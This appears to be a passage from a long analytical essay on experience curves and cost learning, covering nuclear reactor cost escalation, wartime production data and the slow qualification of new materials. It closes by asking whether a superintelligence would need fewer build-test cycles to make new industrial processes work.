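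A single rate for a whole technology can also hide large differences between its parts. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. The core of the machine, the stack, may get cheaper with worldwide production, while the cost of engineering and construction depends on local experience. Suppose an installation costs $100, half for a stack with a 20 per cent learning rate and half for building work that never gets cheaper. The first doubling of production cuts the total by 10 per cent. After ten doublings the total is about $55, compared with about $35 if the early trend had continued, and the next doubling cuts it by only 2 per cent.

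Competing designs also slow learning if their makers cannot use each other's experience. If two designs split the market equally, each is one doubling of cumulative output behind where a single design would be. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, both cost 25 per cent more than a single design would have.

Learning rates can also rise. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (2015) found that the experience curves of five of eight energy technologies bent downwards, towards faster learning. The researchers link the bends to government programmes that promoted the products. Four of the five were lighting products, so this is weak evidence about process plants.

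### Does production cause the fall?

Governments use experience curves to justify subsidies, arguing that paying for early units will make later ones cheaper. This argument holds only if production causes the fall in cost. Cost could fall as production rises for at least three other reasons.

Falling costs may be causing the growth in production, because lower prices raise demand. Research elsewhere may also be making the product cheaper, regardless of how much is produced. If that research cuts the cost by 7.2 per cent a year while cumulative production doubles every three years, the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling, and the data follow Wright's law perfectly although production has had no effect. Larger plants can produce the same pattern. A rule of thumb is that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power 0.6, so doubling its size cuts the cost per unit of capacity by 24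 per cent. If plants double in size each time cumulative output doubles, the industry will appear to have a learning rate of 24 per cent even if its engineers have learned nothing.

Forecasting tests do little to distinguish between these explanations. Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas by using data up to a past date to predict later costs that were already known. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on their 51 products, fitting each forecast to only five yearly changes. Wright's law was only slightly better than assuming that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, even though they gave it the true future production, which no real forecaster would have.

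The two methods agree because cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate in most industries. It adds up all past output, so one bad year barely changes it. In the data for styrene, a raw material for plastics, yearly production growth varied by about 9 percentage points, while growth of the cumulative total varied by less than 1. When cumulative production grows this steadily, nobody can separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

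The tests are more useful for showing how uncertain any forecast is. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated cost as a random walk that drifts downwards and tested this on 53 technologies. The 2017 study extended the method to Wright's law. If experience grows steadily, the typical error of a forecast is

yearly noise × √(*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* the number of yearly changes in the data. The error is in the logarithm of cost. For solar modules the noise is about 0.145. A forecast ten years ahead from five yearly changes has a typical error of 0.145 × √30, or 0.79, which means that the true cost could easily be 2.2 times higher or lower than the forecast. A new industry with two or three plants has less to go on than that.

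War production gives a better test of whether making more of something lowers its cost, because armies ordered weapons according to military need rather than price. Output also rose and then fell, which makes the effect of production easier to separate from the effect of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, gathered 152 monthly records of the labour needed to make American ships, aircraft and vehicles in the Second World War, along with early and late unit costs for more than 500 military products. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and dropped sharply the next spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

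Across the labour records, a steady trend over time accounted for a third of the fall and experience for the rest. For unit costs, the time trend accounted for 60 per cent. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that production experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". These results are the best evidence that building more of something does make it cheaper, and also that the usual learning rates exaggerate the effect. The labour records alone give the usual learning rate of 20 per cent, but allowing for the time trend and studying month-to-month changes reduces it to about 14 per cent. For total unit costs, the same adjustments reduce the rate from about 7 to about 4 per cent.

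The result for labour is more robust. In a third set of data, on contract prices, the effect of experience disappeared when each category of goods had its own time trend, though the data were too noisy to rule out an effect. Under other plausible assumptions about how much factories had made before the war, the time trend's share could reach about 70 per cent.

Even the half attributed to "experience" may not come from practice on the factory floor. Early work on the Liberty ships, American cargo ships built by the thousand, credited the huge savings in labour to learning. Peter Thompson later found better records of the yards' equipment and concluded that most of the gain came from extra capital. A study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped rising when production was cut back, contrary to Wright's law. In a large chemical company, Sinclair, Klepper and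 Cohen found that cost reductions tracked production most closely for products with their own process research projects. They argue that firms pay for such research when they expect to sell a lot, and that past sales shape this expectation. If they are right, production matters largely because it leads firms to fund research, and a superintelligence with far more research capacity might need to build fewer units to get the same savings.

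The wartime factories also had an advantage over pioneer plants because they mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. Boeing had built only 134 of its 6,981 B-17s when it settled the basic design, and the later changes mainly made room for new weapons. The wartime learning rates measure how quickly people improve at making something that already works. The owner of a pioneer plant first has to get it working, and the early plants in Rubin's data became more expensive during that stage.

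## Negative learning: the cost of nuclear reactors

The flue-gas equipment in Rubin's data became more expensive for a few years and then cheaper, but American and French nuclear power stations became more expensive for decades while utilities built dozens of them. Economists call this negative learning, meaning that unit cost rises as producers make more units.

### How analysts measure it

Analysts usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is the full cost of a plant except the interest that accumulates during construction. They divide it by the plant's capacity, correct for inflation and plot the result against the total capacity built so far, as for any experience curve. If the cost rises from $2,000 to $2,600 per kilowatt (kW) while total capacity doubles, the learning rate is −30 per cent.

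Leaving out interest makes costs easier to compare across countries and decades, but it hides the cost of delay. If an owner spends the money evenly over six years at 7 per cent interest, the final bill is about 23 per cent above the overnight cost. Over twelve years, it is about 54 per cent above it.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) calculated a learning rate of −115 per cent from the overnight costs of 107 American reactors, meaning that each doubling of capacity more than doubled the cost. That rate can't have held throughout, because going from one reactor to 107 takes nearly seven doublings, which would have multiplied the cost more than 150 times. The actual rise between the 1960s and the 2000s was about tenfold, according to *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). *Nuclear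 power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) also finds that costs in seven countries fell quickly at first and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s.

An average over all reactors could still hide savings within each design. Eash-Gates and colleagues therefore looked separately at the four American designs with more than 8 gigawatts of capacity. Beyond that point, according to an international guideline, costs should fall by 6 per cent each time capacity doubles. Costs rose in all four designs, and in three the first plant was the cheapest. But plants with the same reactor model often differed in much of the rest of the plant.

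### The French programme

France seemed the country most likely to avoid negative learning, because one state utility, EDF, ordered 58 reactors of a few standard types. It ordered most of them in large batches, starting from an American design by Westinghouse.

For a long time, nobody outside the industry knew how costs had changed from one reactor to the next. In *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000* (2009; journal article 2010), Grubler estimated the cost of each reactor from EDF's total construction spending in each year. He assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then falls, and used construction dates to divide each year's total among the reactors being built. In 1998 francs, the cost rose from about 4,200 per kW in 1974 to 10,000 in 1990, about 2.4 times as much. It reached 14,500 for the last four reactors, nearly 3.5 times the 1974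 figure, but this estimate is the least certain because few reactors were under construction after 1990 and Grubler had to average those years together.

In 2012 the Cour des comptes, the French state auditor, published construction costs for each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, found that these costs rose by a factor of only about 1.5 from the first pair to the last. That factor depends on which late pair is compared with the first. Civaux, the last, cost €1,251 per kW in 2010 euros. Chooz, which EDF built to the same design and finished two years earlier, cost €1,635, nearly twice as much as the first pair, Fessenheim.

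The table averages the auditors' figures for the pairs of each type and adds Grubler's construction times.

| Type | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Average construction time (months) | Average overnight cost (2010 euros per kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | 870 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | 1,070 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | 1,120 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | 1,220 |
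| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 126 | 1,440 |

By these averages, the overnight cost rose by a factor of 1.65. Including interest at 5 per cent would raise that to about 1.9, because the N4 reactors took twice as long to build. Grubler's spending totals included interest, which explains part of his disagreement with the auditors.

Most of the rise came with changes of type. Repeating a type sometimes saved money: Civaux cost 23 per cent less than Chooz, and the second pair of reactors at Paluel cost 24 per cent less than the first. But in CP1, the type EDF repeated most, the cheapest pair was among the first finished, and the last pair cost a third more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimate that each earlier reactor of the same type cut the cost by about 0.6 per cent, while each earlier reactor of any type was associated with a rise of about 1.2 per cent. They had only 29 pairs, and size, total experience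 and construction time all rose together, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects. They got significant results only after merging the overlapping variables into two composite ones, so the gain from repetition is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering and pre-opening costs, about 14 per cent of the total. Including these costs would raise the level of French costs, but it would change the trend only if the later reactors accounted for more than their share of the omitted amount, and the reply gives no evidence that they did.

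### The dispute over seven countries

The reply mainly targeted *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. A summary of the same title from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where two of the three worked, concludes that "there is no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology". Early reactors became cheaper in several countries, the later rise was much milder outside the United States, and South Korean costs fell throughout.

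Koomey and colleagues answered that the early declines came from demonstration reactors, some of only a few tens of megawatts, whose costs are a poor guide to those of 1,000-megawatt plants. Among modern reactors, they found a decline only in South Korea, where the national utility supplied the figures and no independent body had audited them. They also objected to the use of overnight cost and complained that nobody could check the data, which the Breakthrough Institute has since put online. In the American Nuclear Society's *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*, Lovering rejected the charge of cherry-picking, pointing out that the paper showed rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan.

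The critics are right about the modern record, since costs rose in most countries in the sample after about 1970. But one country with falling costs, if its figures are sound, is enough to show that the technology does not make rising costs inevitable. Both sides agree that nuclear power has no single learning rate and that costs depend on each country's institutions.

### Recent first units

Most reactors that Western utilities have started building since 2005 are the first of a new design in their country. Three of the four projects below use the EPR, a large French-German reactor. The fourth, Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, has two Westinghouse AP1000s.

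| Project | First cost estimate | Latest cost | Planned start | Actual or expected start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | €3 billion | About €11 billion | 2009 | 2023 |
| Flamanville 3, France | €3.3 billion | €13.2 billion in 2015 euros | 2012 | December 2024 |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain (two reactors) | £18 billion in 2015 pounds | Up to £35 billion in 2015 pounds | 2025 | About 2030 |
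| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | $14 billion | About $35 billion | 2016 and 2017 | July 2023 and April 2024 |

The estimate ratios run from about 0.25 to 0.5, worse than RAND's average for pioneer plants at most stages of design. They are not strictly comparable because only some of the figures include interest and inflation. The estimates also stayed too low long after work had begun. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report that by 2010 and 2011 the owners had raised the figures for Olkiluoto and Flamanville to about €6 billion each. Both figures then roughly doubled again.

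How far Hinkley Point C has overrun depends on which estimate one starts from. Watts (2026), in *Hinkley Point C Is Late*, recalls that in 2007 the head of EDF's British business promised power before Christmas 2017, but builders poured the first concrete only that year. Pentz Gunter (2026), in *Cost creep or cost leap?*, an extract from a book against nuclear power, lists cost estimates that rise from $19 billion to $59 billion but gives no price year, so inflation must account for some of the rise.

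Vogtle is a small test of learning between consecutive units. Unit 3 took 147 days from first criticality to commercial operation, and Unit 4 took 75. Published estimates put Unit 4's cost 20 to 30 per cent below Unit 3's. That would be an excellent learning rate for a single doubling, but the two units shared a site, a workforce and much of their engineering, so any split of the bill between them is partly arbitrary. China's experience with the AP1000 did not carry over to Vogtle. China had brought four AP1000s into service by 2019, yet Vogtle still cost about $15 per watt, according to *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, a talk by Liu, who led the 2025 Chinese study.

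### South Korea and China

The Breakthrough Institute attributes South Korea's falling reactor costs to importing large, proven foreign reactors before developing its own design, and to having a single utility design, build, own and run all its reactors. Keeping costs low may have weakened quality control. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for reactor parts, and the authorities had to shut several reactors to replace the parts.

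Liu and colleagues found that Chinese reactor costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Chinese builders typically finish a reactor in five to six years, about half the time American and French builders take. The cost figures also lack an independent audit. Liu and colleagues compiled them from news stories, statistical yearbooks and environmental assessments, then removed interest at an assumed rate of 3.5 per cent. A wrong interest rate would shift the level of the costs but could hardly produce the halving.

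Liu thinks that China mostly did not learn by building reactors, although it appears to have. He found no significant learning for one of its two main older designs, and some for the other that he could not separate from the savings of putting four or six units on one site. Firms that put up the buildings got faster with experience, but firms that installed the equipment got slower as it became more complicated. The second unit of a pair took about as long as the first. The fall in cost most closely followed the rise in the share of work that went to Chinese companies, because some Chinese components, such as tubes and cranes, cost half as much as imported ones.

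China can make that saving only once, because when nearly every part is Chinese there is little left to replace. This fits the level costs since the early 2000s. The saving also doesn't carry over to reactors built abroad. By Liu's figures, the Chinese reactor that costs about $2 per watt in China costs twice as much in Pakistan. China's first units of new designs also had cost overruns, like first units elsewhere. The cost of the two EPRs at Taishan rose from an estimated 50 billion yuan to 85 billion.

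### Why American costs rose

Eash-Gates and colleagues used government accounts that break the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items. The plant's cost rose between 1976 and 1987 although the reactor stayed the same, and 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings.

They then modelled the containment, the airtight steel and concrete building around the reactor, in more detail. The cost of each cubic metre of concrete or steel is

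material price + hourly wage ÷ volume that a worker installs per hour

Suppose concrete costs $150 per cubic metre, and each cubic metre takes five hours of labour at $60 an hour. The total is $450 per cubic metre. If the work takes twice as long, the total is $750. If it takes eight times as long, the total is $2,550, and cheaper concrete would hardly reduce it.

From 1976 to 1987, output per hour on reactor construction sites fell by 40 per cent for steel workers and by half for concrete workers, several times more than in construction generally. In a survey at six plants, workers were idle or unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools or because crews got in each other's way. At Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, a South Carolina project that its owners abandoned in 2017 after spending $9 billion, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen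 times more slowly than the industry's estimating guidelines assume.

After 1987, redesign did more to raise costs. The AP1000 cools itself in an emergency by letting air flow between a steel vessel and a separate concrete shell, so operators don't need to act quickly. In earlier designs, the two layers supported each other. Once Westinghouse separated them, each had to stand alone, and the steel became five times thicker. The new design was safer and simpler on paper, but it needed more steel and more welding on site. The thicker steel was the largest single cause of the rise in the containment's cost after 1987.

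Over the whole period, Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 per cent of the increase in the containment's direct cost to research and redesign, about 30 per cent to safety staff and checks interrupting work on site, and most of the rest to sites becoming less productive for other reasons. They had to judge which cause lay behind each change, so the split is rough. The model covers only direct costs, and the containment's direct cost is 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total cost. However, the supervision and concrete problems apply to other buildings too.

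### Physical surprise and the other causes

Very little of this involves materials behaving unexpectedly. The first reactor at Taishan did shut for about a year in 2021 because of damaged fuel rods, less than three years after it opened, and EDF found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of its newest French reactors decades after construction. Neither problem explains a construction overrun. Reactor costs are therefore good evidence that paper estimates of construction go wrong, but not that a new plant's costs rise because nobody could predict its physics.

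Changing safety rules explain a good deal of the American record. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* uses the Lovering data to show that reactors under construction during the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. New rules made builders tear out and redo finished work. But costs had been rising before the accident, and Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before it. Florida's St. Lucie 2 took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kW under the same regulator. In France, Grubler saw little pressure from regulators and blamed rising costs on EDF's move to larger reactors and French industry's wish to replace a proven American design with its own.

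Lost skills matter more for the recent projects. No American utility started building a reactor between 1979 and 2009. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020) stresses that the builders of the first Western units after the long gap had to rebuild their supply chains as well. At Flamanville, EDF spent years repairing substandard welds in the main steam pipes, although the French industry had welded such pipes on dozens of earlier reactors.

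One-off designs make all of this worse, because they leave each crew with little to repeat. At the 6 per cent learning rate in the guideline, the last of 100 identical reactors costs about a third less than the first. If the 100 are split into 25 designs of four reactors each, the last of each design costs only 12 per cent less than its first, and a modest increase in complexity from one design to the next cancels the saving. A country can thus build 100 reactors and learn about as much as one that has built four. Reactors that share a name can also differ in design. EDF says that British rules forced 7,000 changes to the EPR for Hinkley Point C, which increased the steel by 35 per cent and the concrete by 25 per cent.

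Britain plans to reuse the altered design at Sizewell C, on the Suffolk coast. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Sizewell C* (2026), puts the cost at £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion and expects full operation in 2039. The government argues that copying Hinkley Point C will reduce the risk. The committee is unconvinced, and notes that no comparable power station anywhere has been finished on time and on budget.

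## New materials: the time from laboratory to market

Reactor builders mostly use steels and concretes that engineers already trust. A process that needs a new material takes longer still, because someone has to develop the material before a plant can rely on it. Carl Bosch's team could not find a metal that would resist damage from hot hydrogen, so they redesigned the ammonia converter instead.

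### From a sample to a product

A new material usually has to pass through five stages:

- Discovery: researchers find or design a composition with useful properties, often in samples of a few grams.
- Scale-up: a producer learns to make it by the tonne. A thick ingot cools more slowly than a small sample, so its internal structure can differ.
- Measuring scatter: engineers find out how much its properties vary from batch to batch.
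- Qualification: a customer or regulator checks that the material, and parts made from it, are good enough for a particular use.
- Adoption: customers change their products, tools and factories to suit it.

Measuring scatter takes a lot of work. An aircraft designer cannot use a steel's average strength, because about half the steel is weaker than that. Designers of critical parts use a value that at least 99 per cent of the material should exceed, with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose an engineer tests *n* pieces and uses the lowest result as that value. The chance that all of them miss the weakest 1 per cent is 0.99^*n*, which drops below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches 299. Engineers who can assume a particular statistical distribution for the strengths need fewer pieces, but the pieces must still come from different batches, because tests on one ingot don't measure how ingots vary. The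 American handbook of design values for aircraft metals, MMPDS, requires ten production lots.

### The figure of 10 to 20 years

The US National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) says that new classes of material typically take about 10 to 20 years to get from initial research to first use, and quotes a 2008 National Research Council report that gives the same range. Thomas Eagar, a materials engineer at MIT, wrote an article on the subject in 1995. *Bringing New Materials to Market*, a summary of how he describes the article in lectures, puts the gap between discovery and large-scale production at 20 years.

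These sources use different endpoints. In the 2011 document's example, the lithium-ion battery took 20 years to go from a laboratory concept to wide use, but companies were selling it in 1991, some 15 years after the concept. The evidence also consists of chosen examples. Eagar's article listed nine materials that each took about 20 years, but it is easy to list others that took far less.

| Material | Start | Use | Years |
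|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion batteries | Laboratory concept, mid-1970s | Wide use, late 1990s | 20 or more |
| Tin-silver-copper solder | Invented 1994 | Worldwide standard for electronics, 2006 | 12 |
| Ferrium S53, a landing-gear steel | Designed from about 2000 | First flight, December 2010 | About 10 |
| Ferrium M54, a related steel | Design began January 2007 | First flight, about September 2014 | Nearly 8 |
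| Neodymium magnets | Reported 1984 | Commercial production, 1986 | 2 |

The magnets reached the market quickly because they could replace samarium-cobalt magnets in existing products at a time when manufacturers worried about cobalt supplies. The solder replaced one containing lead, but it melts at a higher temperature, so electronics makers had to adjust their production lines. Many did so only when European and Japanese rules forced them to. Lithium-ion batteries needed new products to put them in. So 10 to 20 years is a reasonable figure for a material that needs a new product or factory, but too long for a close substitute. All these cases are successes, so they don't show how many materials never reach the market.

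NIST's *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) reported that nobody had a consistent way to measure time to market across materials and industries. This made it hard to tell whether any programme had shortened that time.

### The Materials Genome Initiative

President Obama launched the Materials Genome Initiative in June 2011 to help American companies develop and deploy new materials at least twice as fast, at a fraction of the cost. Federal agencies had spent more than $1 billion on it by 2023.

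The initiative promotes computed databases, which let researchers search for a material before making it. The Materials Project, online since early 2011, lists calculated properties of crystals and is free to use. Metallurgists rely more on CALPHAD, a method that began in the 1950s. They estimate the energy of each phase (each distinct crystal structure or liquid) in mixtures of two or three elements and fit formulas to the results. A program then combines the formulas to estimate which phases will form in an alloy of many elements at a given temperature.

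Engineers link these calculations into a chain. One model calculates the structure that a heat treatment will produce, and another uses that structure to calculate the material's strength and toughness. Designers work backwards from the properties the customer wants to a composition and a manufacturing process.

The 2011 document described the limits of such models. Researchers could measure how atoms vibrate over trillionths of a second but could not use those measurements to predict how a material would wear over years.

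### QuesTek's steels

The best-documented results come from QuesTek Innovations, which the metallurgist Greg Olson and two colleagues founded in 1997. The company designed its S53 steel to replace landing-gear steels that need a toxic cadmium coating. SERDP-ESTCP, the US defence research programmes that supported the work, says that S53 met its targets with two minor exceptions, slightly low yield strength and somewhat faster visible corrosion. Rival stainless steels that metallurgists had developed by trial and error were strong enough only when made in small batches. S53 costs $15 to $20 a pound, compared with $3 to $5 for the usual steel, so finished parts cost 40 to 80 per cent more.

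Certification took much longer than QuesTek expected. In 2006 Tufts, Kuehmann and Trester, from QuesTek and the defence company General Atomics, planned to begin flight tests late that year. By mid-2007 they had measurements from ten production melts, reported in *Qualifying Ultrahigh-Strength, Corrosion Resistant Landing Gear Steel for Flight* (2007). According to Olson and Sebastian's *Genomic Materials Design*, the steel received approval in November 2009, and a landing-gear piston made from it first flew on a T-38 training jet on 17 December 2010.

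NIST's *Materials Innovation Case Study* gives the time each stage of M54's development took. QuesTek chose the composition in about 8 months, mostly by calculation. It spent 28 months on small melts, a 1,500-pound pilot melt and heat-treatment trials. The manufacturing stage took another 54 months, during which a steelmaker produced three 12-ton melts, QuesTek gathered the design values, and suppliers made trial parts. The first production order took the last 16 months. The Navy used the steel in a hook shank, the part that connects a carrier aircraft to its arresting hook.

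QuesTek had to wait for each round of government funding, and its suppliers had to fit small trial runs between commercial orders. Little of the delay that NIST describes came from metallurgical surprises. There was one small scale-up error, when a machinist's tests on a softened version of the steel poorly predicted how the hardened parts would cut.

QuesTek also reduced the wait for design values. Olson and Liu (2023), in *Genomic Materials Design*, describe an earlier project on turbine disks in which engineers simulated how strength would change as composition and heat treatment varied within their permitted limits. The simulations gave them the shape of the strength distribution, so they needed only 15 measurements to fix its position and width. Their estimate of the strength that 99 per cent of disks would exceed was within 1,000 pounds per square inch of the figure from about 700 measured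 disks. QuesTek made similar predictions for M54 from three melts, and these gave the Navy enough confidence to pay for trial parts before the handbook listed the steel.

Simulation can miss a cause of variation that nobody has included in it, such as a contaminated raw material, so regulators have reason to be cautious. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Integrated Computational Materials Design software simulates complex materials testing* says that the Federal Aviation Administration will not accept 15 data points plus modelling from a large aircraft maker.

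Olson and Liu also describe a scale-up problem that engineers solved with better data. Makers of single-crystal turbine blades wanted to cast large blades for power stations from alloys used in aircraft engines. Larger castings solidify more slowly, and differences in density make the liquid metal flow, leaving chains of defects called freckles. In the late 1990s engineers understood the physics and knew which dimensionless number governs the flow, but their databases were too inaccurate to calculate that number. About 15 years later, QuesTek used better databases to design a new alloy, and Siemens helped to show that it could be cast at full size. The alloy contained 1 per cent rhenium, an expensive metal, and resisted slow stretching as well as alloys containing 3 per cent.

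### How much faster development became

Olson and Liu say the technology has already met the initiative's goals for speed. Apple announced several new alloys for its watch in 2014, less than two years after it acquired the method. Tesla had a new aluminium alloy for very large castings in less than two years, while it was still building the factories. Thomson (2025) reports in *MIT's Steel Research Group leads to groundbreaking national materials initiative* that SpaceX got a key material for its Raptor rocket engine in a few years instead of a decade or more.

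Olson has a stake in this account, and the companies have published few dates. If the dates are right, the same method took two years at Apple and nearly eight with the Navy on M54. Apple did not need an outside body to approve the metal, and a weak watch case is far less dangerous than a weak hook shank. SpaceX could test its alloy by firing engines it was willing to lose.

Reviews of the whole initiative are more restrained. The National Academies' *NSF Efforts to Achieve the Nation's Vision for the Materials Genome Initiative* (2023) still gave 10 to 20 years as the typical time and treated doubling the speed as a future goal. Friedersdorf and Warren's *Accelerating Materials Innovation* (2025) found the greatest successes in metals, where industry had been improving CALPHAD for 50 years, and in materials close to existing ones. Models of polymers were often not ready for engineers to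 use, and even alloy designers lacked data on many compositions. These admissions carry some weight because Warren has directed the initiative since 2012. In a 2026 interview on FedTech's *AI Goes Deep Ep. 1*, he discussed why large manufacturers had still not adopted the initiative's methods.

### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. A crystal counts as stable here if, by calculation, it would not lower its energy by breaking up into other known compounds. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little that was new, credible and useful. Many entries were minor variations on known compounds, and calculating that a crystal is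 stable does not show whether it is useful.

On the same day as DeepMind's announcement, a group at Berkeley described the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and measure the results with X-rays. When a recipe fails, software chooses another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

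Other chemists soon objected that the X-ray patterns did not prove what the robots had made. They argued that many of the products were probably known compounds in which different metals share the same positions at random, while the predictions had assumed an ordered arrangement. In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction*, in which a manual check confirmed 36 of the products and left four uncertain. The group also explained that "novel" had meant new to the system that made the predictions, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

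The A-Lab still showed that a robot could make most of a long list of powders in under three weeks, but it made only small amounts and did not test whether the powders were useful.

### AI tools in 2026

By 2026 many laboratories worked this way. *Materials Informatics* (2026) describes MatterGen, a model that proposes crystals with requested properties, and MatterSim, which estimates whether the proposed crystals are stable. Polybot, at Argonne National Laboratory, makes polymers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists autonomous systems that compare trade-offs between catalysts and others that optimize a reaction's yield and scale-up together. Silicon Semiconductor's *The applications driving materials informatics* describes how Microsoft's software reduced 32 million possible battery electrolytes to 18 for laboratory tests at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. One of them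 led to a solid electrolyte that uses 70 per cent less lithium than conventional ones.

The table shows where such tools save time.

| Tool | What it replaces | Stage it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal databases, MatterGen | Searching by trial and error | Discovery |
| Autonomous laboratories | Making and measuring small samples by hand | Discovery and early scale-up |
| Models that read X-ray patterns | Fitting each pattern, which takes about 100 times longer | Discovery and early scale-up |
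| Software that tunes metal-printing settings in about an hour a round | Many printing trials | Scale-up |
| CALPHAD and casting models | Some of the large trial melts | Scale-up |
| Simulated scatter | Hundreds of test pieces | Measuring scatter, if the customer accepts it |

The figures for X-ray patterns and metal printing come from *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026).

Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Born-Qualified* that researchers now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times faster than before, but say that the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion. Some laboratory methods use equipment that has no industrial equivalent. Others would consume a large share of the world's supply of an element, or damage the neighbouring layers in a finished device.

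Spurgeon and colleagues also warn that laboratory measurements can lead researchers to choose the wrong material. Lithium-sulphur batteries were expected to have 5 to 10 times the capacity of lithium-ion ones, and researchers mostly tested them in coin-sized cells for 50 to 200 charging cycles. One cause of lost capacity gets worse after about 100 cycles, and a practical cell also needs components that store no energy. The real advantage is about twofold. An autonomous laboratory that selected materials for the highest capacity in short tests would make the same mistake faster.

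### Whether qualification sets the pace

The development of M54 suggests that discovery had stopped being the slow stage for steels before recent AI tools existed. If QuesTek had chosen the composition instantly, the four-stage total of 106 months would have fallen by 8 per cent, while halving the manufacturing stage would have cut it by 25 per cent. *Revolutionizing Materials Science and Technology to Secure Our Future* (Vaia, Iannacchione and Rollett, 2025) makes the same point about materials generally, and adds that even a variation on a known class can take a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars to become a reliable product.

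Qualification explains only part of the delay. Much of M54's manufacturing stage was spent waiting for money and furnace time, which a rich or determined owner could avoid. Other waits are harder to shorten. The Air Force planned a 12-month flight test of an S53 landing-gear part, which more money could not speed up. Accelerated ageing tests help only if they cause the same damage as normal use. An owner who skips the tests can make parts thicker to allow for weak batches, but that makes an aircraft heavier.

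For materials unlike any in use, scale-up may take longer than qualification. The Volta Foundation's *Defining Materials Qualification Pathways in the Battery Industry* (2026) says that developers can often demonstrate a benefit in the laboratory before they can show that it will survive cell design and large-scale production. Customers can't start qualifying a material until somebody can make it consistently.

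Much of the cost of qualifying a material also arises only once. After M54 passed its tests for the hook shank, the Navy agreed to let it replace an older steel in selected F/A-18 fighter landing-gear parts, generally without testing each part or fully requalifying the steel, according to AIST's *QuesTek's High Performance Ferrium M54 Steel Qualified for Navy T-45 Aircraft*.

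## Would a superintelligence need fewer build-test cycles?

After the Navy had tested M54 steel for one part, it could approve the steel for others with much less work, because it could reuse what it had learned. A superintelligence would start with everything that people have published about materials, reactors and failed plants. It would still need steel, builders and time for concrete to harden. The claim that it would also need repeated, slow build-test cycles rests on four premises:

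1. New processes usually miss their cost or output targets in the first commercial plant.
2. Much of the miss comes from physical behaviour that the designers did not know of.
3. Much of that behaviour lies beyond what anyone could work out from existing knowledge, however well they reasoned.
4. Learning it takes plants of nearly full size that run for long periods.

### How much a missed target matters

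The evidence that plants miss their targets is stronger for cost than for output. Most of the cost estimates RAND studied were too low, but about half of the plants came close to their planned output within a year. Some of those plants had no new steps.

A builder in a hurry could also tolerate many of the missed targets. Cost growth hurts investors, but the plant still gets built. If a new design produces 35 per cent of its intended capacity, a builder with enough steel and workers can build three copies at once and get slightly more output than from one plant working as designed, without anyone understanding the fault.

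Building copies works only for plants that run badly but steadily. The Brownsville plant never ran continuously, and Kemper's two gasifiers and turbines ran together on syngas for a total of 138 hours, so copies of either plant would have added very little. Such plants seem to be a minority. In the sample that Merrow and colleagues collected, three plants, or about 7 per cent, produced a quarter of their design capacity or less. The true share may differ, because firms chose which plants to offer.

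### Missed targets without unknown physics

Poor project definition, selection of low estimates and optimism explain a large part of cost growth, most of which does not come from unknown physical behaviour. Reactor costs, for example, rose for decades with very few physical surprises. A superintelligence could correct most of the low estimates by defining its projects fully, but that alone would not make the plants cheaper.

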